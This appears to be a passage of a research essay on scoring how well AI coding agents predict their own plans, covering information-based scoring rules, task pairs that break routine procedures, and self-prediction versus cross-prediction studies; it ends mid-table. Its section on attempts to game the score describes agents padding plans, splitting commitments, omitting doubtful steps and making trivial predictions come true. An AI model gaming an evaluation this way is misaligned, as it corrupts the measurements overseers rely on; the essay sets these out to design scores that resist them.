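Suppose an agent gives a 99% chance that it will look at the relevant files, and it does so in 99 of its next 100 runs. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is about 0.01. But the user learns almost nothing from it, because nearly every repair involves looking at the relevant files.

A score for plans has to account for how easily each prediction could have failed. If it measured only accuracy, the plan that predicted the least would score best. *Guessing as Compression* illustrates this with someone who sees a small bird. "A sparrow or an ostrich" is at least as likely to be right as "a sparrow", but it would be an absurd guess.

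### What a commitment rules out

The informativeness of a commitment is the range of traces that it rules out, weighted by how likely those traces were. The base rate *b* supplies the weights, since a step with a base rate of 0.05 fails to occur in 95% of comparable runs. If the commitment comes true, its surprise in bits is

surprise = log₂(1/*b*).

A prediction that rules out half of the comparable runs carries one bit, and one that rules out three quarters carries two. "I will look at the relevant files" has a base rate of 0.99, so it carries about 0.01 bits. C4, the commitment to make the repair in `locale_table.json`, carries 4.3 bits.

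The weights matter because the number of possible traces is unlimited. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that people who guess try to balance accuracy against informativity, which Linnemann and Azhar (2024) describe as the number of complete answers a guess rules out. Counting answers works for a race with five runners but fails for agents, because "I will not delete the repository" rules out countless traces, almost none of which would have happened anyway.

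A long description can be less informative than a short one. A page about the agent's general approach to debugging may rule out less than the words "I will fix the locale table". Extra detail adds information only where comparable runs differ. If the file-reading tool always starts at the first line, "I will read `parser.py` from the top" rules out nothing more than "I will read `parser.py`". Informativeness is also separate from importance. A correct prediction of a temporary file's name would carry far more bits than a correct prediction of whether the agent deletes the repository, even though a user cares far more about the repository.

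### Popper on risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962) made a similar demand of scientific theories in *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*. The eclipse observations of 1919 had impressed him as a student. Einstein's theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Nobody would have expected this before Einstein, and the eclipse photographs could have shown that it was false.

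Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, whom he knew in Vienna. When Popper described a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, Adler explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that would contradict the theory. Adler could use it to say that a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one both need to prove something to themselves.

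Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. He thought a theory was better the more events it ruled out. He called it a "soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail.

In a plan test, the null model plays the role that Popper gave to what we would have expected without the theory. The comparison is limited because Popper was concerned with general theories, and one edit to a file doesn't establish anything that general.

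### How people trade accuracy against precision

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied how much error people will accept in return for precision. In the three experiments in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the answer was 159. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the answer.

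Such a preference might help people decide whom to consult, as an early version of the task in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) illustrates. Participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for quick estimates and later found out the truth. They then chose which aide they would rather consult in future.

Yaniv and Foster explained the preferences with a model that scores an estimate by adding two terms, one based on its width and one on its error relative to that width. If *t* is the true answer, *m* the midpoint of the estimate and *g* its width, the relative error is |*t* − *m*| / *g*. This is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow UN estimate and 16/250 ≈ 0.06 for the wide one. The narrow estimate has the larger relative error, but in the model its precision outweighs that.

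This part of the model is hard to apply to plans. An estimate of 150 can earn credit for being close to 159, but a wrong file name, such as `parser.py` instead of `locale_table.json`, usually can't. The model would better suit numerical predictions, such as how many times the agent will run the tests.

People who produce estimates also seem to sacrifice accuracy for precision. In the 1997 experiments, 44 students answered 42 questions as precisely as they felt comfortable doing, and 55% of their intervals contained the truth. Another 43 people had to give intervals that they were 95% sure of, but only 43% of those intervals contained the truth. The median participant in that group would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. Still, people's errors tended to be larger when they gave wider intervals, with an average correlation of 0.82 in the first group and 0.76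 in the second.

If language models write plans the way people give estimates, a model can write a precise plan without claiming to be nearly certain of it. This is a good reason to ask the model for probabilities separately instead of inferring them from the plan's level of detail.

Precision can also fall without any change in accuracy. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes an experiment in which people recalled a filmed robbery. After 40 days they made as many statements as they had soon after the film, and about 90% were correct both times, but two independent judges confirmed that the later statements were less precise. Measured by hit rate alone, their memory would have seemed unchanged, and a specific plan and a vague one could likewise get the same score.

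### Two plans with five hits out of six

Suppose two agents make the same six commitments in the date-parsing task, and each keeps five of them. One agent misses only C4, because it makes the repair in `parser.py`. The other makes the repair in the locale table but misses C6, because it doesn't run the full test suite at the end.

| Commitment | Base rate | Surprise in bits | Agent that misses C4 | Agent that misses C6 |
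|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: opens `parser.py` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| C2: searches before editing | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C3: runs the failing test before editing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| C4: repairs `locale_table.json` | 0.05 | 4.32 | – | 4.32 |
| C5: leaves test files alone | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C6: runs the full suite after editing | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
| Total | | | 1.4 | 5.4 |

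Both plans have a hit rate of 83%, but the plan that was right about the locale table scores almost four times as many bits. Most of the difference comes from a single commitment, so one lucky guess could produce it.

### Why surprising hits alone reward wild guesses

A score that rewards correct predictions for being surprising but doesn't penalize wrong ones is easy to exploit. Suppose one of 20 repairs is in the locale table. An agent that predicts the locale table every time is wrong 19 times but scores 4.3 bits for its one hit. An agent that predicts every time that the repair will be somewhere else is right 19 times and scores 19 × 0.074 ≈ 1.4 bits, about a third as much.

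An agent could even guarantee the reward within a single task. If a repository has 20 files, each equally likely to need the repair, the agent can commit to repairing every one of them. One commitment will come true and earn 4.3 bits, and the other 19 will not lower the score.

Something similar happens to professional forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used a formal model to show that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They found results consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation. The experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were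 the worst forecasters over the long term.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a single signal predict extreme outcomes more often, and so get more of them right. An agent that always blames a data file when it sees the words "French month names" would occasionally look brilliant for the same reason.

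### Charging for misses

The repair is to ask the agent for a probability *q* and compare it with the base rate, whichever way the run turns out:

score for a hit = log₂(*q*/*b*)

score for a miss = log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)).

Hope and Korb (2004) proposed this rule for programs that sort cases into classes in *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*. An agent that states the base rate scores zero every time. An agent that gives C4 a probability of 0.8 scores log₂(0.8/0.05) = 4.0 bits for a hit and log₂(0.2/0.95) ≈ −2.25 bits for a miss. The agent that blamed the locale table in all 20 repairs would now score 4 bits once and −2.25 bits 19 times, for a total of about −39 bits.

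The score is the logarithmic penalty for stating the base rate minus the penalty for the agent's own forecast, converted to bits. Since the agent can't influence the first penalty, it still does best by stating its true belief, and the rule is proper. If the true rate is *p* and the agent states it, its average score is

*p* log₂(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)).

This is the information gain over the base rate, and it is never negative. In the ten-run example, the agent gave C4 an 80% chance and made that repair seven times, for an average score of 2.13 bits per run. A forecast of 70% would have averaged 2.17 bits.

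Applied to the two plans, with invented probabilities for the other commitments, the rule gives these scores:

| Commitment | Base rate | Stated probability | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.03 | −0.74 |
| C2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.08 | −1.00 |
| C3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.58 | −2.00 |
| C4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +4.00 | −2.25 |
| C5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.08 | −1.00 |
| C6 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.25 | −2.00 |

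The agent that misses only C6 scores about +2.8 bits, while the one that misses only C4 scores −1.2. The second agent would have scored higher on this run by repeating the base rates, even though five of its six commitments came true.

A scoring rule needs to compare forecasts with the base rate, not with an even chance. An older rule by the statistician I. J. Good gives zero only for a forecast of 50%. Hope and Korb show the flaw with a doctor who knows nothing about individual patients and tells each one, with 90% confidence, that they don't have a disease that 10% of people carry. Good's rule gives this doctor an average of 0.53 bits per patient, while Hope and Korb's rule gives zero.

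They also criticise a later rule by Kononenko and Bratko for penalising misplaced certainty far too lightly. Under that rule, a correct prediction made with certainty cancels out a wrong one made with certainty.

This rule's weakness is its sensitivity to small base rates. Across the 95% confidence interval for C4's base rate from 20 runs, the reward for a hit at 80% ranges from 1.7 to 9.6 bits. If no earlier run had made the repair in the locale table, the formula would divide by zero. Hope and Korb start their frequency counts at 0.5 to avoid extreme probabilities. With 20 runs and no occurrences, this gives a base rate of 0.5/21 ≈ 0.024 and a reward of 5.1 bits. This convention is sensible, but researchers should still report how much the total depends on one or two rare commitments.

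### Attempts to game the score

An agent with no motive to game a score can still pad its plan out of habit, and this distorts a poorly designed score just as deliberate padding would.

An agent can raise its hit rate by padding its plan with near-certain commitments. If it adds ten with a base rate of 0.99, such as "I will read some code", and all of them come true, its hit rate rises from 5/6 to 15/16. Under the information rule, these commitments add nothing to its total score if it gives each one a 99% chance, but they can still raise its average. An agent whose only commitment is C4, on which it loses 2.25 bits, averages −2.25. Adding ten commitments that score zero raises that average to about −0.2. Researchers should therefore use the total, or give every agent the same fixed set of questions so that none can choose how many commitments its score is averaged over.

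Calibration can be gamed in a similar way. A comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* describes people who are rewarded if 90% of their intervals contain the truth. With ten intervals, their best strategy is to make nine trivial, such as "between 0 and ∞", and one that is sure to miss. An agent could likewise look perfectly calibrated by giving a 90% chance to nine steps that always happen and one that never does. With base rates of 0.999 and 0.001, it would lose about 4.7 bits in total under the information rule.

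Suppose the agent splits C4 into "I will edit `locale_table.json`" and "My final patch will change `locale_table.json`". These predictions almost always come true together. If a grader scores them separately at 80% each, the agent earns 8 bits for knowing one fact, or loses 4.5 bits for getting it wrong.

Joint scoring removes the difference by scoring the second claim with its probability and base rate given the outcome of the first. Once the agent has edited the table, both are close to 1, so the second hit adds about log₂(1/1) = 0 bits and the total stays at 4. The totals for the two plans above have the same problem on a smaller scale, because adding their bits assumes that the six steps occur independently. Six yes-or-no commitments have 64 combinations of outcomes, too many to estimate from 20 earlier runs, so a researcher will usually have to group the obviously connected commitments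 and treat the groups as independent.

**Omitting the doubtful step.** An agent that is unsure about the locale table can leave out C4 and present five safe commitments. People do much the same. In earlier experiments that Goldsmith and colleagues summarise, participants could skip questions and lost money for wrong answers. The share of their answers that were correct rose, but the number of correct answers fell. They skipped even more questions when the penalty was ten times the bonus.

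Under the information rule, an agent that knows its own uncertainty has no reason to stay silent on the hard steps. If it correctly thinks there is a 40% chance that it will repair the locale table, it earns 0.8 bits on average by stating the 40% and nothing by staying silent. A poor forecaster could still protect its score by staying silent on those steps. A fixed question set that includes the location of the repair prevents this, as long as the agent has to give a probability for each answer.

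An agent can score well by predicting trivial but rare details. For example, it could announce that it will create a temporary file called `scratch_7319.py`. If the base rate is 0.001 and the agent gives a 99% chance, a correct prediction earns almost 10 bits, more than twice the reward for C4. An agent that can read its plan while it works can easily make this prediction come true. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Withholding the plan from the acting agent removes this influence, but the agent might habitually choose the same file name and so still predict this unimportant detail correctly.

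Neither probabilities nor joint scoring will fix this, because the prediction is informative. Somebody has to decide which facts matter. A fixed question set settles this by covering the repair and leaving out temporary files. For commitments that the agent volunteers, the people who would approve the plan can assign weights, perhaps 1 for the location of the repair, 0.5 for running the failing test and 0 for the name of a temporary file. They should set the weights before the run and apply the same weight to a hit and a miss. If they doubled the reward for hits but not the penalty for misses, the agent would again gain by exaggerating. Weighted scores no longer measure information, so it makes sense to report the unweighted bits as well.

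### Should an honest planner stay vague?

Rewarding specific predictions may seem unfair when a task is uncertain, because an agent that hasn't seen the repository might truthfully say "I will look around and then decide". It could also encourage the agent to invent specifics. People give in to this kind of pressure. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers so precise that their confidence fell below their own standard, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They could avoid this when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

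This objection would defeat a score that counted only surprising hits. But when predictions carry probabilities, an agent can name a specific event and still state its uncertainty. If it gives C4 a 50% chance and makes that repair in half of its runs, it scores about 1.2 bits per run on average. If it claims 95% instead, it gains 4.2 bits for each hit and loses 4.2 for each miss, so its average score is zero. If the agent answers "I don't know yet", the grader can enter the base rate, which scores zero.

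Hope and Korb's experiments show that a learning program can score higher by leaving out connections when it has little data. They trained four programs on artificial data, and in the hardest case gave them only 50 examples. Three of the programs always treated the answer as dependent on all the available clues, and they scored between −0.13 and −0.28. The fourth, CaMML, could treat the answer as unrelated to the clues, and it scored −0.01. With 5,000 examples, CaMML did find connections and scored 0.10.

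The objection is partly right. An agent can't give probabilities for files whose names it doesn't know, and the user may be better off with a short partial plan than with a list of forecasts about every possible file. But even a partial plan can specify how the agent will resolve its uncertainty. "I will check the month names first, and edit the parser only if they are correct" doesn't specify where the repair will be, but the agent would violate this plan if it edited the parser without checking the names.

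## Tasks that require an unusual procedure

An agent asked how it will fix a bug can either work out what it is going to do or recall how programmers usually fix bugs. On an ordinary bug, both methods give the same plan, so a match between the plan and the trace doesn't show which method the agent used.

To tell whether an agent knows its plan or is reciting the usual workflow, a researcher needs tasks that require a different procedure. Using the usual workflow as the null model stops a recitation from earning credit, but an agent that knows exactly what it will do also earns none if it is about to follow that workflow.

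### How strong the routine is

Liu and colleagues collected 21,120 runs that show how coding agents behave when given unusual instructions. Four models worked under the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) and seven variations.

| Variation | What the agents tended to do |
|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept to the standard steps. GPT-5 mini kept to some of them, often without reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly just read code and patched it. |
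| No reproduction step | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced bugs, but less consistently than with no plan at all. |
| No validation step | Some runs validated the patch anyway. |
| Run existing tests first and last | GPT-5 mini ran them first. Devstral-small looked through the code before running them. |
| Add a summary of changes at the end | Little changed, except that DeepSeek-R1 often failed to write valid tool calls. |
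| Patch before reproducing | Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching. |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 kept closer to the plan. The others changed little. |

Devstral-small's behaviour under the reordered plan is the clearest sign of a model keeping to its usual procedure instead of following the plan. DeepSeek-V3 seems to follow the reordered plan more closely, but it also tends to skip reproduction when given no plan, so the new order may have matched what it usually does.

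Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance with the plans was 13% lower on average. The agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and instead checked their patches with tests already in the repository. This result comes from only 31 issues, which the researchers chose because at least one model had solved them under the standard plan. It doesn't show whether the agents complied less because the issues were harder or because they were less familiar.

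The researchers wrote all of these plans, and nobody asked the agents what they expected to do. The study therefore shows how strong the routine is, but it contains no cases of an agent wrongly predicting its own behavior. If asked, Devstral-small might have correctly said that it would reproduce the bug first regardless of its instructions. Oota and colleagues did have agents write their own plans, but for ordinary benchmark tasks.

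### Pairs of tasks that differ in one fact

A better test would use two versions of the same task that differ in one fact, which the agent learns before the run. In the unusual version of the date-parsing task, the test runner might not be installed, the date code might have moved to another folder, or the project might require a patch before any new test. The researcher asks for a forecast in each version, runs both versions repeatedly, and checks whether the forecast changes as much as the behaviour does.

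Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built the closest published equivalent, for agents that work in a command-line terminal. A model studied successful runs, listed the assumptions behind them, and changed the environment so that one of them no longer held. For example, it might make read-only the folder where the agent had been writing its results. The instructions and the grading stayed the same. The researchers kept a pair of original and changed tasks only if the original solution failed on the changed task, an adapted one worked, and a strong model could still solve the changed task at least some of the time.

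These pairs came from the habits of one model, GPT-5.5, but they also worked for other models. Across seven models and three sets of tasks, 91% to 99% of runs encountered the changed part of the environment.

The "disclosed" version of the experiments, in which agents are told about the change but given no advice on how to adapt, is the better model for a plan test. In most of the experiments the agents had to discover the change for themselves, and an agent can't plan around a change it doesn't know about.

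Singh and colleagues measured success but collected no forecasts. The closest work on forecasting change is *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. In one test, a model sees a transcript in which its prompt contained a hint, and must predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Both trained models did much better than the untrained one. Unlike a plan test, this test covers a single answer rather than a whole procedure.

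The forecasts for the two versions should come from separate copies of the agent, because a copy that sees both can tell which fact matters by comparing them. As in the withheld arm, the acting agent shouldn't see the forecast.

### Scoring the shift

Suppose an agent runs the full test suite after its last edit in 90% of ordinary runs. In the unusual version, where the test runner is missing, it tries to run the suite in 20% of runs. The grader counts an attempt even if it fails. The agent forecasts 90% for the ordinary version and 80% for the unusual one. These figures are invented.

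On the ordinary version alone, this forecast is perfect. But the behaviour fell by 70 percentage points between versions and the forecast by only 10, so the share of the change that the agent foresaw is

(0.8 − 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

An agent that described the usual procedure in both versions would score 0, and one that predicted the whole change would score 1. With 20 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in behaviour is roughly 48 to 92 points. The share is therefore between 0.11 and 0.21, and even the upper end is low.

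People make similar errors. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes an experiment in which students imagined a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces and estimated how likely they and other students were to help.

| | Alone | In a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Actually helped | 50% | 23% |
| Prediction for other students | 72% | 50% |
| Prediction for oneself | about 90% | about 90% |

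The students predicted 22 of the 27 points for others and none for themselves. Jarrett (2012) reports in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* that Emily Balcetis and David Dunning found the same pattern for giving to charity in a bad mood and for cheating anonymously. People may flatter themselves by predicting that they will help or give, so the error may be smaller for a neutral task such as running tests.

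The predictions for other students also show why a researcher should report a forecast's level as well as its shift. The predicted shift was nearly right, but the predictions were 22 points too high for students who were alone and 27 points too high for those in a group.

Forecasts can also shift too far. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which telling people that their help with a web survey was crucial raised their predictions of taking part but had relatively little effect on whether they did. A reminder just before the survey had the opposite effect, substantially changing how many people took part but hardly changing their predictions. An agent told to patch first might likewise lower its forecast of testing first from 90% to 10%, while habit keeps the real rate at 70%. The forecast would fall by 0.8 and the real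 rate by 0.2, so the agent's share would be 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This ratio becomes erratic when the behaviour barely changes. Over many pairs it is better to fit a slope. If Δ*f* is the change in the forecast and Δ*b* the change in behaviour for each pair, the slope is

Σ Δ*f* Δ*b* / Σ Δ*b*².

Pairs with large changes in behaviour then count the most. A researcher can look for such pairs in trial runs, but should measure the change again in new runs before scoring. Otherwise the selection will favour pairs whose measured change was large by chance, and the forecasts will appear to underestimate changes more than they do.

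### The agent may overlook the fact

An agent might keep its forecast at 90% because it overlooked the sentence about the missing test runner. That would be a reading failure and only weak evidence about the agent's self-knowledge.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) contains a suitable control. The paper tests language models on familiar tasks under changed rules, such as arithmetic in base 9. A model that gets a sum wrong may have ignored the base, so the paper also includes a much easier question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). For the date-parsing task, the question could be "What will happen if you call the test runner?" The researcher should ask it after the forecast, so that it doesn't draw attention to the fact about the test runner. If the answer is wrong, the researcher should report that forecast separately.

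Passing this check doesn't mean that an agent will act on the fact. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' working environments and recorded separately whether agents came across them and whether they used them. On terminal tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. On everyday app tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution in 98% of runs and called it in 0.5%. Agents may sometimes have held back because a file labelled as the solution could reasonably seem off limits. But Singh and colleagues found a similar gap where using the information was clearly legitimate. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the changed environment in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%.

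A researcher should keep the runs in which the acting agent ignores the fact, because they are part of the behaviour that the forecast is supposed to predict.

### The unusual version may simply be harder

Agents may act more erratically on a hard task, which makes their steps harder to predict however well they know themselves. In the example, the agent's expected Brier score rises from 0.09 in the ordinary version to 0.52 in the unusual one. A perfect forecaster's score would also rise, from 0.09 to 0.16, because a step that happens 20% of the time is harder to predict than one that happens 90% of the time. So 0.07 of the increase comes from more erratic behaviour and the other 0.36 from a wrong forecast.

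This correction doesn't cover every effect of difficulty, since the agent's steps on a hard task may also depend on what it finds. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that difficulty matters even when agents know about the change. On their easiest set of tasks, average success fell from 84% to 53% when the change was undisclosed. Disclosing the change recovered only 72% of the loss on average.

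The control is a third version of the task that is about as hard as the unusual one but can still be solved with the routine, such as the same bug in a larger and messier repository. The researcher can adjust its difficulty in trial runs until the agent succeeds about as often as it does on the unusual version. If the forecasts are just as poor on the control, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

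It would also be sensible to include a version with one extra, irrelevant sentence, because small changes to a plan can make some agents fail. When Liu and colleagues added a summary step to the end of the plan, DeepSeek-R1 had tool-call failures on 413 of 497 issues.

### The brief may give the procedure away

If the task description tells an agent to use a certain tool, the agent can copy that step into its forecast. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied the instruction files that many repositories now include for coding agents. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. This shows that agents can depart from their defaults when told to, but an agent that has read the instruction needs no foresight to predict that it will use uv.

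The brief should therefore state the fact and leave the procedure to the agent, as in the disclosed version of Singh and colleagues. Even then, "the test runner is not installed" strongly suggests that the agent won't run the full suite, so it is better to score what the agent commits to doing instead, such as writing a short script that feeds French dates to the parser. The researcher can also ask someone who sees only the added sentence to list the steps it suggests, and score those steps separately.

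A required order is a special case because it is itself an instruction about procedure. It can still be worth testing, since you can't tell from the brief whether the agent will follow it. An agent with Devstral-small's habits would have to predict that it probably won't follow the order.

### The unusual version may become familiar

Once developers train a model on many tasks that lack a test runner, working without one becomes routine. The agent's forecast may then shift correctly because the model has learned how such tasks usually go.

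This can happen even if the model has never seen the test tasks. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on terminal tasks after replacing half of the ordinary ones with altered versions. Its success on new altered tasks rose from 11% to 28%, while its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Narrow training can also have the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues found that a model trained only on app tasks used the hidden solutions in such tasks less often than one trained on a broader range of terminal tasks (3.7% against 6.3%).

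Keeping the pairs private helps, but it isn't enough if developers train on the same kinds of change. The researcher should introduce new kinds of change in each round and compare them with older ones. If an agent foresees the shift only for the older kinds, it has probably learned a second routine. The researcher can also estimate a base rate from other tasks with the same change. If agents without a test runner usually skip the full suite, a forecast of 20% is no longer impressive.

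The behaviour also needs to be measured again after any further training. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### Predicting the routine and wrongly following it

Suppose the agent reads that the test runner is missing but still gives a 90% chance that it will try to run the full suite. It tries in 18 of 20 runs, gets an error message each time, and hands in the repair unchecked. Its prediction about itself is accurate even though its planning is poor.

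Psychologists call the human version of this habit the Einstellung effect, in which people persist with a learned solution when a better one is available. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tests agents for a similar habit by giving them many equivalent tools and silently changing which ones work partway through a run.

The possible results for a pair are as follows.

| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays routine |
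|---|---|---|
| **Forecast changes** | Accurate forecast, adapted procedure | The agent overestimates how far it will adapt |
| **Forecast stays routine** | The agent underestimates how far it will adapt | Accurate forecast, poor procedure |

A test of self-prediction should give full marks for accuracy in the bottom right cell and penalize the bad procedure only in a separate measure of task success. This is one of the more useful results for a user, who can see the mistake in the plan before the agent makes it. The user gets no such warning when an agent describes a sensible procedure and then falls back on its habits.

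However, an accurate forecast in that cell is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The forecast and the behaviour both match the routine, as they do on an ordinary task, so the agent may only have recited how repairs usually go. Because the behaviour did not change, the share of the change that the agent foresaw is undefined (0/0), and the pair does not affect the slope.

It would help to ask the agent two separate questions, "What does this task require?" and "What will you do?" An agent that is only reciting its usual routine will probably give that routine in answer to both. It would be much more impressive if the agent said that the task calls for a check without the test runner but that it will probably call the runner anyway, and then did so, because neither the usual routine nor a correct understanding of the task would lead to that forecast.

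## Whether another model predicts the agent as well

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing task correctly predicts that it will make the repair in the locale table. It may have used information about itself, or it may have inferred this from the words "French month names", as any competent programmer would. One way to find out is cross-prediction, which means giving a different model the same task and asking it to predict what the agent will do. The agent's self-advantage is how much better it predicts its own steps than other predictors do.

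The argument from self-advantage has three premises.

1. The agent predicts its own steps better than an outsider does.
2. The outsider had the same information and is about as capable.
3. The gap does not come merely from the outsider's being a different sort of model.

If all three hold, the agent must have used something that only it has. The third premise matters because a predictor can answer by working out what it would do in the agent's place. This method works very well when the agent predicts itself, and it would work almost as well for a closely related model. If the agent predicts itself better than a dissimilar model does, that is therefore weak evidence of private knowledge.

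### Short answers, after training

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later studies build on or dispute. They asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model was shown an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write, or shown a number sequence and asked whether the number it would write next was even. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

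They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompts not included in the training. The table shows how often each predictor was right.

| Predictor | Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

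Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, so ability can't explain why it scored lower than Llama in the first column. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

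The advantage was limited, though. Before training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, about the same as always giving the most common answer. GPT-3.5's advantage after training was less than one percentage point. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer when the user asked if they were sure. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

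Even trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer on properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model internally works out its next word and then reads off the property. If asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and answer "u". This would explain the failure on stories, which are too long to work out this way. An agent's run is often longer than a story and also depends on what the tools return, so the same mechanism could probably predict only the first step or so of a plan.

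### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and have different training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that such differences alone could produce the gap. They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. None of the models had been trained in self-prediction.

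The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. They calculated which sentence the model gave a higher probability, and they asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" A model with special access to its own knowledge should give answers that match its own probabilities better than a near-twin's. In simplified form, the test fits the equation

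*r*(A, B) = α + β × similarity(A, B) + γ × same(A, B).

Here *r*(A, B) is the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. The last term is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. A positive γ would mean that a model predicts its own answers better than similarity explains.

Answers from more similar models fitted better, but answers from the model itself had no further advantage. On 294 pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, answers from unrelated models fitted slightly better than the model's own after accounting for similarity. Answers from the near-twins did not fit significantly better or worse than the model's own. The results were much the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

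This doesn't overturn the earlier result. The models had no training in self-prediction, and a question about good English is not a question about the model itself. The correlations on grammar also never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. But Song and colleagues are right that a comparison between two very different models can't establish the third premise, and Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity beyond giving both models the same kind of training.

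*Me, Myself, and π* reports that models without any special training did better, on average, at tasks about themselves than other models did at the same tasks about them (p = 0.021). Its 796 items cover four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its own response, forecast the judgement it will reach after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, recognise which of several prompts produced a text it wrote, or write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

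The paper reports no comparison with a near-twin. It deliberately uses tasks on which models respond very differently, so a model can't succeed just by knowing the usual answer. But these differences also make each model's own response a poor guide to what the others would do. The result therefore supports the first premise but doesn't settle the third.

GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would conclude after reasoning about a dilemma were closer to those conclusions than its immediate answers were. This finding is harder to explain by similarity. GPT-5.2 was evidently doing more than reporting its first reaction, but it may have relied on general knowledge of the conclusions careful reasoning about such dilemmas tends to reach, which another model could have too.

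### Predictions of behaviour rates

Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) made the broadest comparison so far. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Their nine evaluations covered factual knowledge, demographic bias and lying under pressure, as well as pushback and misconduct with tools.

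Each evaluation had several conditions, such as the school subjects in which a user might challenge a correct answer. The predictor gave a rate for each condition, and the score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The table gives the averages.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
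| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
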